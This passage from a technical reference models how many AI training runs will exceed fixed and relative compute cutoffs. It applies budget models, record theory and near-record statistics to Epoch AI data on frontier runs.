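| 2027 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 39 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 48 | 48 | 33 | 34 |

The published columns are differences between cumulative medians. These only approximate the median number of new models in each year, because medians do not add the way averages do, especially when a few simulated years with a very low L produce very high counts. Even so, no figure differs from the formula by more than one run. Under the formula with k = 1, the counts for the two cutoffs should also always differ by 14.6 runs, because the cutoffs are one order of magnitude apart. The published gaps are 15, 15, 17 and 14.

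A straight line in the annual count makes the cumulative count a parabola. If the annual count starts at a and rises by s each year, the total after n years is

n × a + s × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n, which is why Kumar and Manning describe the growth of their totals as superlinear but subexponential. Epoch AI, using a different method, also finds that its counts accelerate but grow more slowly than an exponential. An exponentially growing total always takes the same time to double, while a total that grows with the square of time takes longer to double each time. If such a total took four years to build up, it doubles after another 1.7 years and doubles again 2.3 years after that.

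The count of models above a cutoff ten times as high follows the same line, shifted later by the time the frontier takes to grow tenfold, which is about 20 months at 4.1-fold growth a year. The number of new models above 10^26 FLOP in one year is therefore roughly the number above 10^25 FLOP about 20 months earlier.

The count depends on the budget only through a logarithm, so even large errors in the budget have a limited effect. Doubling total compute adds (ln 2)/L, or about 4.4 runs, to a year's count above any fixed cutoff below the frontier, whether the count was 10 or 100 before. By this calculation, the higher training share that Kumar and Manning tried should add about 19 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, compared with the 24 added in their simulation.

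The growth rate of the largest run also has a muted effect on how fast the count rises. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If that continued with L at 0.158, the annual count would rise by 10.2 runs a year, with an interval of 8.8 to 11.3.

### Other values of k

A straight line appears only when k is exactly 1. The table shows the annual count above 10^25 FLOP for four values of k, with the same compute growth and L as above. The last column shows the count within one order of magnitude of the largest run, and this count is the same every year.

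| k | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 183 | 14.3 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 37 | 48 | 64 | 14.7 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 32 | 39 | 48 | 14.6 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 14.3 |

k has little effect on the count near the frontier. A lower k leaves less compute for runs in the top order of magnitude, but it also shifts that compute towards the smaller runs in that group, where the same compute covers more runs, and the two effects almost cancel. Far below the frontier, nothing offsets the change, so k has a large effect on the 2028 count above 10^25.

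When k is below 1, each order of magnitude of compute holds more runs than the one above it (2.5 times as many at k = 0.6). As the frontier grows, the fixed cutoff falls further below it, so the count takes in ranges that hold more and more runs. After some years, the annual count grows almost exponentially, by a factor of G^(1−k) a year, which is 1.76 for 4.1-fold growth and k = 0.6. The count in Kumar and Manning's simulation, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, grows in much the same way. Its cumulative medians above 10^25 imply 30, 57, 93 and 160 new models in the four years from 2025, a little below the formula's figures in the later years.

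When k is above 1, each lower group contains fewer runs than the one above it, and the annual count levels off at (1/L) × k/(k − 1). At k = 1.1 the ceiling is 70 runs a year, however large the budget becomes. The cumulative count would eventually grow linearly instead of quadratically.

The baseline range for k, from 0.9 to 1.1, therefore includes two different long-run futures, and by 2028 its two ends differ by 27 runs a year at the EU's cutoff. There is some reason to prefer the lower half of the range. The rule implies that the number of runs of size m falls off as a power law, in proportion to m^(−α) with α = 2 − k, so a k above 1 would mean an exponent below 1. Newman reviewed power laws in many fields in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* and put most natural exponents between 2 and 3. The exponent for the intensities of wars, 1.80, is among the lowest in the review,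 and Newman writes that exponents below 1 are "rarely, if ever, seen". They are possible when a distribution has an upper limit, as the distribution of a year's run sizes does, so this argument makes k above 1 suspicious without excluding it. The data also leave out small models, which is another reason to expect a lower k.

How k was estimated adds some doubt, because k is the slope of a line fitted on logarithmic axes. Newman warns that this method gives biased exponents. In Newman's test on a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, a least-squares line through the histogram gave 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. Kumar and Manning plotted cumulative shares of compute rather than a histogram, so the bias in their estimate may be smaller or in the opposite direction. But a difference of 0.1 in k is enough to change the count for 2028 from 48 to 64.

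When k is below 1, the number of runs in the budget model falls off exponentially with the logarithm of size, as record theory often assumes. Record theory's tail scale β is then 1/(1 − k), or 10 at k = 0.9.

### A trend in L

A trend in L would change both patterns. Suppose L starts at 0.158 in 2025 and falls by 10% a year, with k at 1 and the budget growing as before. The number of runs within a factor of ten of the largest then rises from 14.6 to 16.2, 18.0 and 20.0, which is 11% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's median scenario. The annual count above 10^25 becomes 23, 34, 46 and 63, compared with 23, 32, 39 and 48 under a constant L. The largest run grows more slowly, which lowers the count slightly, but the extra runs at every size outweigh this. If L rose instead, the count near the frontier would shrink, and the count above 10^25 would rise more slowly.

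The available data are not enough to determine whether L has such a trend. L can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025. The 14 models from 2024 with compute estimates total 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest used 3.8 × 10^25, so L was at most about 12%. In the first half of 2025, Grok-3 accounts for 4.6 × 10^26 of 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 60%. Both percentages are too high, because the list omits smaller runs and gives no estimate for several large models, including five from 2025. Epoch AI inferred some of the compute figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models of known size. With swings and errors this large, a decline of 10% a year would take many years to detect.

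The distribution of chips is now partial evidence against the low L that Kumar and Manning expected. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will probably keep adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

L is the leading developer's share of all training compute multiplied by the fraction of its own training compute that it puts into its largest run. L therefore need not rise when that developer's compute grows faster than the world's. If the developer's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third annually. L then stays constant only if the fraction going to the largest run falls by a quarter each year, as it might if the developer trains more large models instead of one much larger one.

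## New largest runs as a record process

The budget model gives the size of each year's largest run but doesn't describe how the frontier moves between one run and the next. The frontier moves in steps, staying level for months until some developer finishes a larger run. Record theory is the study of such steps. K. N. Chandler started the field in 1952, and Alfréd Rényi proved one of its central results in 1962. A record is a run larger than every earlier run, and by convention the first run in a series counts as one. All counts from Epoch AI's data below, and all calculations based on them, are this reference's own.

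### Records among independent draws

Suppose that the sizes of n runs are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. Each of the n runs is then equally likely to be the largest, and the last one is the largest with probability 1/n. The shape of the distribution has no effect on this result, which depends only on the order of the sizes. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of records:

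1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The sum follows the area under the curve 1/x, which is ln n, and the gap between the two approaches Euler's constant, 0.577.

Rényi showed that records in such a series are independent of one another. Whether the hundredth run is the largest so far does not depend on the order in which the first 99 arrived. Krug uses this independence in *Records in a changing world* to derive the variance of the number of records, which is about ln n + 0.577 − 1.645.

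Records also become rare. The largest of the first m runs is still the record after n runs if the largest of all n is among the first m, which has probability m/n. The record at run 300 therefore has an even chance of still standing at run 600. Wergen (2012) points out in *Records in stochastic processes* that this probability falls so slowly that the average wait for the next record is infinite. By contrast, the record before a late one came, on average, about halfway through the series up to that point. Krug concludes that records of this kind are predictable only with hindsight.

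An excess of records suggests that the draws do not all come from one distribution or are not independent. *"Weather" Records*, by Schmittmann and Zia, describes nine days in late 1998 when the temperature in Roanoke, Virginia, broke the record high for the date five times. The local data began in 1934, so each day had about a 1 in 65 chance of setting a record, and nine days should have produced 0.14 records on average. Neighbouring days share the same weather, so records cluster, but clustering doesn't change the average.

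### The record-setting runs

Kumar and Manning based their forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Among 296 independent draws, the expected number of records is 6.3, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Epoch AI's table of notable models contains 15 records for those years if models from before 2017 are ignored, about four standard deviations more than expected.

The first three of the 15 records count as records only because the count starts in 2017. The largest earlier run, Google's translation system GNMT from September 2016, used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and every run in 2017 used less than a seventh of that. If GNMT is included as the starting record, twelve runs set new records from 2017 to 2023, and two more have done so since.

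| Run | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous record | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Facebook | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10^21 | 1.3 | 583 |
| Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | Sep 2019 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2.5 | 503 |
| T5-11B | Google | Oct 2019 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.5 | 36 |
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | Oct 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 | 211 |
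| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 440 |
| FLAN 137B | Google | Sep 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 | 23 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 | 213 |
| Minerva | Google | Jun 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.08 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 | 259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Nov 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 | 236 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 | 30 |
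| Grok-3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 439 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 142 |

A count of twelve records is even harder to reconcile with independent draws than a count of 15. Epoch AI's table has about 70 models with compute estimates from 2010 to 2016. If those models and the next 296 had all come from one distribution, the expected number of records in the later group would have been ln(366/70), or about 1.7. The timing of the records doesn't fit independent draws either. About three fifths of the models from 2017 to 2023 date from the last three years of that period. Independent draws starting in 2017 would have produced about one record in those three years, but there were seven.

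The list is uncertain because Epoch AI considers even its "confident" compute estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, and ten of the 14 steps are smaller than that. Minerva is a further-trained version of PaLM, so a strict count of separate runs would exclude it, and GPT-3.5, at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would take its place. FLAN's figure is more than five times that of LaMDA, a closely related Google model of the same size. If FLAN used only as much compute as LaMDA, it would drop off the list, and Megatron-Turing NLG and ERNIE 3.0 Titan would become records.

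A single revision can change several entries. Epoch AI once listed two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, but the current table puts both below 10^21. Under the old estimates, ResNeXt, Megatron-BERT and T5-11B would not have been records. But none of these corrections brings the total close to 1.7.

### A growing number of runs

The first classic repair keeps a single distribution but lets the number of draws grow. Yang proposed it in 1975 to explain why athletes break Olympic records so often. Suppose that N(t) new athletes compete at step t, each as likely as any other to be the best so far. The chance that one of the newcomers holds the record is their share of everyone who has competed up to then. If N grows by a factor q at each step, this share settles at

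1 − 1/q

Records then occur at a constant average rate, because the growing number of attempts offsets the growing difficulty. Yang estimated that the pool of athletes grew by a factor of 1.08 from one Olympics to the next, which implies about a 7% chance of a record in each event at each Games. Actual records were far more frequent, so Yang concluded that population growth was not the main cause.

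The same is true of training runs. At 18% annual growth in the number of notable models, a year would have a 15% chance of at least one new record. But six of the seven years from 2017 to 2023 had one. That share would require the number of runs to grow sevenfold a year.

### A steady rise in size

Ballerini and Resnick proposed the second repair in 1985, also for sports. They assumed that performances improve steadily while the random variation around the trend stays the same. For training runs, this is the earlier trend model for ln C, with steps counted in runs instead of years. If the typical run grows 4.6-fold a year and developers finish 42 notable runs a year (the average for 2017 to 2023), the drift in ln C per run, d, is ln(4.6)/42, or 0.036. The typical run size then grows 3.7% from one run to the next.

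Ballerini and Resnick proved that with positive drift the record rate settles at a constant above zero if the random part has a finite mean. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, explain that if extreme values are common enough to break this condition, a single huge draw can hold the record for so long that the drift never catches up. Training compute is very unlikely to behave this way on a natural-log scale, where even a millionfold jump is only about 14 units.

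For most distributions, the constant rate has no simple formula. The exception is the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many independent draws when the underlying distribution has an exponential or similar tail. The probability that a Gumbel variable is below y is exp(−e^(−y/β)), where β is the tail scale. The chance that the nth run is a record is then

p(n) = (1 − e^(−d/β)) / (1 − e^(−nd/β))

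The formula has a simple interpretation. With no drift, the nth run competes on equal terms with every earlier run, so its chance is one in n. With drift, a run from i steps back counts as only a fraction e^(−id/β) of a competitor. Adding up these fractions, including 1 for the newest run itself, gives the total number of effective competitors, and p(n) is one divided by that total. If d is zero, every fraction is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/n. If n is large, the oldest runs hardly count and the chance settles at

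1 − e^(−d/β)

This is Yang's result with q equal to e^(d/β). In the exponential part of the tail, making every run larger by a fixed factor changes the number of runs above a high level in the same way as doing more runs of the old size. If sizes follow a Gumbel distribution, a forecaster who sees only the records therefore cannot tell the two causes apart.

Multiplying the constant rate by the number of runs per year gives the number of records per year, which for small d is close to g/β, where g is the yearly drift. The number of runs cancels out. Doubling the number of runs in every year would add almost no records, because each run would have twice as many recent competitors.

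The formula can be tested on the spread of run sizes. In Epoch AI's table, the training compute of the 64 models from 2023 with compute estimates has a standard deviation of 1.9 orders of magnitude. A Gumbel distribution with that spread has a β of about 3.4 natural-log units. With 4.6-fold growth a year, the formula gives 0.44 records a year, or three in seven years, but there were actually twelve.

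The Gumbel distribution therefore does not fit the sizes of all notable runs. Much of the spread comes from very small models such as PeptideBERT, which used a billionth of Gemini Ultra's compute and was far too small to set a record. Among the largest runs, sizes must fall off much faster than the overall spread implies. Franke and colleagues find the same relationship in theory, with a given drift having a larger effect on a narrow distribution than on a broad one. A forecaster should therefore estimate β from the largest runs, and can do so directly from the sizes of past records.

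### Jumps from one record to the next

Suppose that the number of runs falls off exponentially with the logarithm of compute, at least near the top. The chance that a run exceeds level y is then proportional to e^(−y/β). Let R be the logarithm of the current record. Among runs that beat R, the share that beat it by more than x is

e^(−(R + x)/β) / e^(−R/β) = e^(−x/β)

The level of the record cancels, and so would any trend, because a trend multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number. Each new record therefore exceeds the last by a random amount with mean β, regardless of the last record's size or how long it stood. Wergen gives this argument for draws from a fixed distribution, and it also works with drift as long as the current record lies within the exponential part of the tail.

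The jumps between successive records are thus independent and share one distribution, so the record values form a renewal process with steps in log compute instead of time. The record dates generally do not form a renewal process. When draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, each wait for a new record tends to be longer than the last. With drift, the waits no longer lengthen, but they generally still depend on one another. The Gumbel distribution is again an exception.

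The 14 jumps in the table have a mean of 0.80 natural-log units, a factor of 2.2, with a standard error of about 0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.70, close to the mean, as expected for an exponential distribution. The size of a jump has almost no correlation with the wait before it (−0.04). These results are consistent with an exponential tail, but 14 jumps with errors this large can't prove it. At a β of 0.80, each tenfold increase in the frontier produces about three records, and growth of 4.6-fold a year produces 1.9 records a year.

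With this β, the model needs a trend. Schmittmann and Zia show that the average record after t independent draws from an exponential distribution is β × (ln t + 0.577). Such draws would have raised the frontier less than fourfold from 2017 to 2023, but it rose about 7,600-fold.

The budget model's β of 10 at k = 0.9 describes how the number of runs changes with size below the year's largest run, where the model's distribution ends. Record jumps measure how quickly larger runs become rarer beyond the previous maximum, where they do so much faster than below it. Applying the budget model's β to records would make a typical new record thousands of times larger than the last.

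The jumps between the last few records have been irregular. Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out less than nine months later, with GPT-4 Turbo holding the record for 30 days in between. Grok-3 followed 14 months after Gemini Ultra. It used seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra according to Epoch AI's table of notable models, but nine times as much (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) according to its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. On the higher figure, Grok 4 used only 9% more compute than Grok-3.

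An exponential distribution regularly produces both 2.4-fold jumps and sevenfold or ninefold ones, so the contrast between them need not mean that growth is accelerating. With a β of 0.74, the mean of the 12 jumps up to Gemini Ultra, about 7% of jumps are at least sevenfold and 5% are at least ninefold. GPT-4 was a jump of nearly eightfold.

The same distribution gives the next record a probability of e^(−0.69/0.80), or 42%, of passing 10^27 FLOP, because Grok 4 used half that much compute. The total of several jumps follows a gamma distribution. After four more records, the expected increase is 3.2 natural-log units, a factor of about 25, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction.

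The timing of the next record is harder to forecast. The average wait in the table is 229 days. An Epoch AI overview that links to survey data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, so its record had stood for about a year. If waits were exponential with a 229-day average, about one in five would last at least a year, so a wait this long is not unusual by itself.

Other evidence suggests that the pause is more than chance. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so developers have not lacked the means for larger runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies have been spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long and costly runs. If they continue, a drift estimated from past runs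 will be too high for the next few years.

### Telling drift from growth in the number of runs

The order and spacing of records might show which of the two repairs is right. *On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) proposes a test based on the correlation between successive waiting times. According to the paper, the correlation is positive under linear drift, so short waits tend to follow short waits, and negative when the spread of the distribution increases with time. The paper treats a growing population as a special case of increasing spread.

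Other results contradict this test. Krug shows that with a growing population, the chance of a record at one step is independent of records at earlier steps, as in the original theory. If the growth is steady, successive waits are therefore uncorrelated in the long run, not negatively correlated. For drift, Franke and colleagues prove the same independence for Gumbel-distributed sizes. In simulations with several other distributions, they find that two records in a row are less likely than if records were independent. They measured this for neighbouring steps early in a series, which isn't quite the same as measuring the correlation between waits, but the result doesn't support the claim that one record makes another more likely. Berdahl and colleagues wrote their paper in 72 hours as an experiment in fast science, and they give no derivation for the signs they report.

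The test is still useful in a weaker form. A clear correlation, positive or negative, would be evidence against steady population growth as the only cause of the records. Finding no correlation would leave both explanations open, because neither steady population growth nor drift with Gumbel-distributed sizes produces one.

The training-run data are too few even for the weaker version. Across the 14 waits in the table, the correlation between each wait and the next is −0.03. Without the first wait, which depends on the unusually large GNMT run of 2016, it is −0.43. The standard error is almost 0.3 in both cases, so neither value differs reliably from zero. Waits measured in days also combine changes in the number of runs with changes in the chance that each run is a record. Berdahl and colleagues warn that the test is hard to use in practice, especially on series that leave out the failed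 attempts.

The growth rates are better evidence. For population growth alone to explain the records, the number of runs would have to increase about sevenfold a year, and the actual rate is far lower. Drift can explain them with a growth rate that analysts have measured directly, but only if β is close to the value estimated from the jumps. The typical run and the number of serious contenders for the record could also both be growing.

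Berdahl and colleagues collected 171 series with 5,278 records in sport, games, biology and technology. In roughly two thirds of the series, the waits between records were compatible with an exponential distribution, as a steadily growing population would produce. But the fitted growth rates were at most 0.8%, so they concluded that other causes also contributed. Supercomputer performance and the cost of gene sequencing improved exponentially, with records arriving at a roughly constant rate. Frontier training compute is more like these two series than like most sports, where records improve slowly.

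### Runs that set no record

A record process counts only runs larger than every earlier run, and most of the runs that regulators care about are not records. In 2024 no run in Epoch AI's data used more compute than Gemini Ultra, so there were no records that year, but about 20 new models passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above that cutoff, which ends in mid-2025, contains only four record-setting runs: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and Grok-3.

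Record theory by itself can forecast only one fixed-cutoff event, the first crossing. The first run to pass a cutoff above the current frontier must be a record, as Grok-3 was at 10^26 FLOP. After that, other developers can train models at 90% or half of the record's compute without adding to the number of records, so the same sequence of records could occur with three runs a year above the cutoff or with 300.

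The course record for the New York City Marathon leaves out much of how finishing times changed. Berdahl and colleagues report that the record fell by 15% in the race's first five years and by another 5% over the following 40. During those 40 years, the times of the top 100 finishers bunched together and then, from about 1983, spread out again, which the nearly flat record doesn't show. Similarly, to forecast how many training runs will exceed a fixed cutoff, an analyst needs to know how many runs are finished each year and how their sizes are distributed below the record.

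## Runs close to the largest: near-records and fixed cutoffs

Statisticians have extended record theory to include observations slightly below the record. Gouet, López and Sanz (2007), in *Asymptotic normality for the counting process of weak records and δ-records*, call an observation a δ-record if it exceeds the previous maximum plus a fixed number δ. If δ is zero, these are ordinary records. A positive δ includes only records that exceed the previous maximum by more than δ, while a negative δ also includes observations that fall short of it by less than |δ|.

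A negative δ is equivalent to a relative cutoff. On the natural-log scale, a run of size C is a δ-record if ln C > ln M + δ, or equivalently C > e^δ × M, where M is the size of the largest earlier run. A cutoff at one tenth of the frontier therefore has a δ of −2.30.

Suppose six successive runs use 10, 2, 0.5, 40, 3 and 30 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cutoff is one tenth of the largest earlier run. The runs of 10 and 40 are records. The runs of 2 and 30 also qualify, and the run of 0.5 is too small. The run of 3 does not qualify, even though it is larger than the run of 2, because the run of 40 has raised the cutoff from 1 to 4.

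*On the number and sum of near-record observations* (Balakrishnan, Pakes and Stepanov) uses "near-record" only for observations that come within a fixed distance of the current record without beating it. Here the term also includes the records themselves, because regulators would count them too. A near-record in this sense is the same as a δ-record with a negative δ.

Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator might apply such a rule one quarter at a time. The rule would cover any model within one order of magnitude of the largest that existed at the start of the quarter, and any larger model. The only difference from the δ-record definition is that the regulator updates the maximum every quarter instead of after every run.

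### Near-records under drift

Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* that, under drift, the rate of near-records settles at a constant above zero, as the rate of records does, if the upper tail has a finite mean. Without a trend, the near-record rate falls to zero unless the distribution has an upper limit.

They also prove that the share of near-records in a long series converges to this constant, and that the number of near-records is approximately normally distributed if very large values are rare enough. The share still converges if the random parts depend on one another in a way that stays the same over time, although it may converge to a different value.

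Their example is the average daily maximum temperature each July in Zaragoza, Spain, from 1951 to 2019, which rose by about 0.05°C a year. Seven of the 69 years set a record, and 17 set one or came within 1°C of the existing record. In a million simulations of the fitted model, the middle 95% of counts of record and near-record years ran from 8 to 26, so even 69 observations leave the underlying rate uncertain by a factor of about three.

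The range is wide partly because near-records cluster. Gouet and colleagues estimate a variance of 23 for the Zaragoza count, but independent events with the same frequency would have a variance of 13 (calculated for this reference). Each record sets the threshold for near-records until a new record replaces it. Many later observations reach that threshold if the record beat the previous one narrowly, but few do if it beat it by a large margin. Even with Gumbel-distributed sizes, for which records are independent of one another, a near-record makes it more likely that the next observation is also a near-record.

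### Poisson arrivals with an exponential tail

These theorems show that the near-record rate is steady, but its size depends on the distribution. The following derivation, a calculation made for this reference, finds it for the simplest case. Suppose that runs arrive as a Poisson process and that near the top their number falls off exponentially with the logarithm of size. Runs with a log size above y then arrive at a rate of

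λ(y, t) = A × e^((g × t − y)/β)

where A sets the level of the arrival rate, g is the yearly drift and β is the tail scale. Let G be the factor by which the frontier grows each year. If only the typical size of a run is changing, g = ln G.

Since each new record exceeds the last by β on average, a frontier that rises by ln G a year needs (ln G)/β records a year. Lowering the bar by a log distance D multiplies the rate at which runs clear it by e^(D/β), wherever the frontier happens to be. Runs within D of the frontier, including new records, therefore arrive at a yearly rate of

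(ln G / β) × e^(D/β)

Time doesn't appear in this expression, so the expected count is the same every year. The arrival level A doesn't appear either. If developers had always done twice as many runs, the largest run and the relative cutoff would both be 2^β times as large. The higher cutoff would exclude just enough runs to cancel the increase.

For example, if G = 4.5 and β = 1.8, there are 0.84 records a year. Multiplying by e^(2.30/1.8), or 3.6, gives 3.0 runs a year within one order of magnitude of the frontier. The median year in Epoch AI's data also had three such runs.

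Two published results lead to the same formula. In *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026) prove that when sizes follow a power law, the number of runs that come close to a record before the next record is set follows a geometric distribution. A power law has an exponential tail on the log scale, with β equal to one divided by the exponent, so every run that clears the lower bar has the same chance, e^(−D/β), of also beating the record. With β = 1.8 and a cutoff of one tenth of the record, 2.6 other runs accompany each record on average, but 28% of records have none.

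The other result relates the number of near-records to growth in the maximum rather than to time. Gouet and colleagues, in a remark in their 2007 paper, give a formula for the expected number of near-records as the maximum rises from one level to another. For an exponential tail, this number is e^(D/β)/β per natural-log unit. In the illustration, the expected number of runs within one order of magnitude of the frontier is therefore 4.6 for each tenfold rise in the frontier, whether the rise takes one year or five.

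The 2020 paper by Gouet and colleagues gives an exact formula for Gumbel-distributed sizes, which can be used to check the approximation at realistic numbers of runs. The formula gives 2.8 near-records a year at 42 runs a year and 2.9 at 84, compared with 3.0 from the approximation. Doubling the number of runs therefore adds about 3% to the count.

The cancellation depends on the exponential shape. If the logarithms of run sizes were normally distributed, the tail would steepen further out. As more runs pushed the frontier outward, β would fall and the near-record count would slowly rise. A fall in β from 1.8 to 1.7 would raise the count from 3.0 to 3.4. Near-record counts generally depend on the tail in this way. According to *Near-Record Values in Discrete Random Sequences* (2022), observations that just miss the record outnumber records when the tail is light and are rarer than records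 when it is heavy.

Kumar and Manning's quarterly rule would cover slightly more runs than the formula predicts, because the cutoff lags behind the frontier. In the illustration, the lag adds 11%, bringing the total to 3.3 runs a year.

### The count above a fixed cutoff

A fixed cutoff c stays at ln c while the tail of the run-size distribution shifts upward, so the rate λ(ln c, t) of runs above it grows by a factor of e^(g/β), or G^(1/β), each year. In the illustration this factor is 2.3, so ten runs above the cutoff in one year would be followed by 23 the next year and 53 the year after. The level of the arrival rate also matters for a fixed cutoff, since twice as many runs of every size would double the count.

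This is the main difference from the budget model, which at k = 1 adds the same number of runs to the count each year instead of multiplying it.

The multiplication can't continue for long, because it applies only while the cutoff lies in the part of the distribution that is exponential. If that part extends one order of magnitude below the frontier, and the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year, a cutoff that starts at the frontier leaves the exponential part after about 18 months. The count then depends on how many smaller runs developers do, and it can't exceed the total number of runs.

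The results are very sensitive to β, as the table shows for G = 4.5. The fourth column gives the number of runs under Kumar and Manning's method, which compares each run with the largest run of the same calendar year.

| β | Records a year | Within one order of magnitude of the frontier, per year | Within one order of magnitude of the year's largest run | Yearly growth factor above a fixed cutoff |
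|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 33 | 17.8 | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.84 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The numbers in the fourth column equal e^(D/β), which does not depend on the growth rate. On average, the largest run of a year lies at a level that one run a year would be expected to exceed, and lowering that level by D multiplies the expected number of runs by e^(D/β).

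Past counts above fixed cutoffs don't show which row is right. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rose fivefold, from four in 2023 to about 20 in 2024, which would need a β of about 0.9. But in Kumar and Manning's data, the number above 10^24 FLOP went from three in 2021 to five in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Those growth factors, 1.7 and 2.2, are closer to the illustration. Above 10^23 FLOP the yearly numbers were 7, 20 and 25. The model predicts this slowdown when a cutoff leaves the tail, and by the end of 2023 this cutoff was 500 times smaller than the largest run.

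### Fitting the tail scale

Near-records can give a more precise estimate of β than the 0.80 from record jumps, because there are more of them. For an exponential distribution, the maximum-likelihood estimate in *Statistical Inference for the Weibull Distribution Based on δ-Record Data* (2019) is a simple average, apart from small corrections at the ends of the series. An analyst takes every run that cleared the relative cutoff in force when it was finished and averages the margins by which they cleared it, measured in natural-log units.

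For example, a run at half the current record exceeds a one-tenth cutoff by a factor of 5 and contributes ln 5, or 1.61. A run that doubles the record exceeds the cutoff by a factor of 20 and contributes ln 20, or 3.00. Near the top of an exponential tail, these amounts have a mean of β wherever the cutoff is set.

The standard error is β divided by the square root of the number of qualifying runs. If β is 1.8, a one-tenth cutoff includes 3.6 times as many runs as the records alone, which nearly halves the standard error. Errors were also clearly smaller than with records alone in the paper's simulations, which used samples of five records with their near-records.

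Hill's estimator, a more familiar method, uses the largest observations in the whole sample. Alcalde and colleagues find that their near-record estimator is about as accurate but requires full measurements of considerably fewer items. It also suits training runs better because it compares each run with the record at the time, which cancels the growth trend. Hill's estimator would mix that trend with the tail, since run sizes grow every year and the largest observations would come almost entirely from the last year or two.

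There is also only one history of AI training to learn from. In *Estimating hazard rates from δ-records in discrete distributions*, Alcalde, Lafuente and colleagues (2025) note that earlier methods for estimating a distribution from records without assuming its form relied on several independent series. Their method needs only one, because near-records give information about values that the records skip.

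To fit β this way, an analyst needs the date and training compute of every run near the frontier. The analyst should also repeat the estimate with several cutoffs, since a true exponential tail would give about the same β each time.

Kumar and Manning's counts can be used for a rougher version of this check. From 2020 to 2023, an average of 4.3 models a year were within half an order of magnitude of the year's largest, 13.3 within one order and 19.3 within one and a half. Setting these averages equal to e^(D/β) gives β values of 0.80, 0.89 and 1.17 (calculated for this reference). The estimate for the narrowest band matches the one from record jumps, but the two are not fully independent because both use the record-setting runs of those years. The rise in β with distance suggests that the number of runs increases steeply just below the frontier and more slowly further down.

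### Testing the shape

The budget model and the exponential tail also predict the ratios between the counts at different distances. At k = 1 the budget model spreads runs evenly on the log scale, so the numbers within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude should be in the ratio 1:2:3. With an exponential tail they are proportional to e^(D/β), whether D is the distance from the largest earlier run or from the year's largest. The table adds up the observed counts for the four years and scales each prediction to the same total of 77.

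| | Within 0.5 orders | Within 1 order | Within 1.5 orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, 2020–2023 | 17 | 53 | 77 | 1 : 3.1 : 4.5 |
| Budget model, k = 1 | 26 | 51 | 77 | 1 : 2 : 3 |
| Exponential tail, β = 1.8 | 21 | 41 | 77 | 1 : 1.9 : 3.6 |
| Exponential tail, β = 0.8 | 4 | 18 | 77 | 1 : 4.2 : 17.8 |

None of the predictions fits closely. The budget model is nearly right for runs within one order of magnitude of each year's largest, but it predicts too many just below the largest. An exponential tail with β = 1.8 puts too small a share of its runs within one order of magnitude. Its total within one and a half orders of magnitude is also too low, at 27 runs over the four years, about a third of the actual number. With β = 0.8, the exponential tail gives the right number of runs within half an order of magnitude, but it predicts 300 within one and a half.

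The misfit is easier to see when the runs are counted in separate half-order bands. The band nearest the largest run has 17 runs, the next band down has 36 and the one below that has 24. Under the budget model, the expected counts are equal. An exponential tail always puts more runs in the lowest band than in the middle one, so no value of β can reproduce the fall from 36 to 24.

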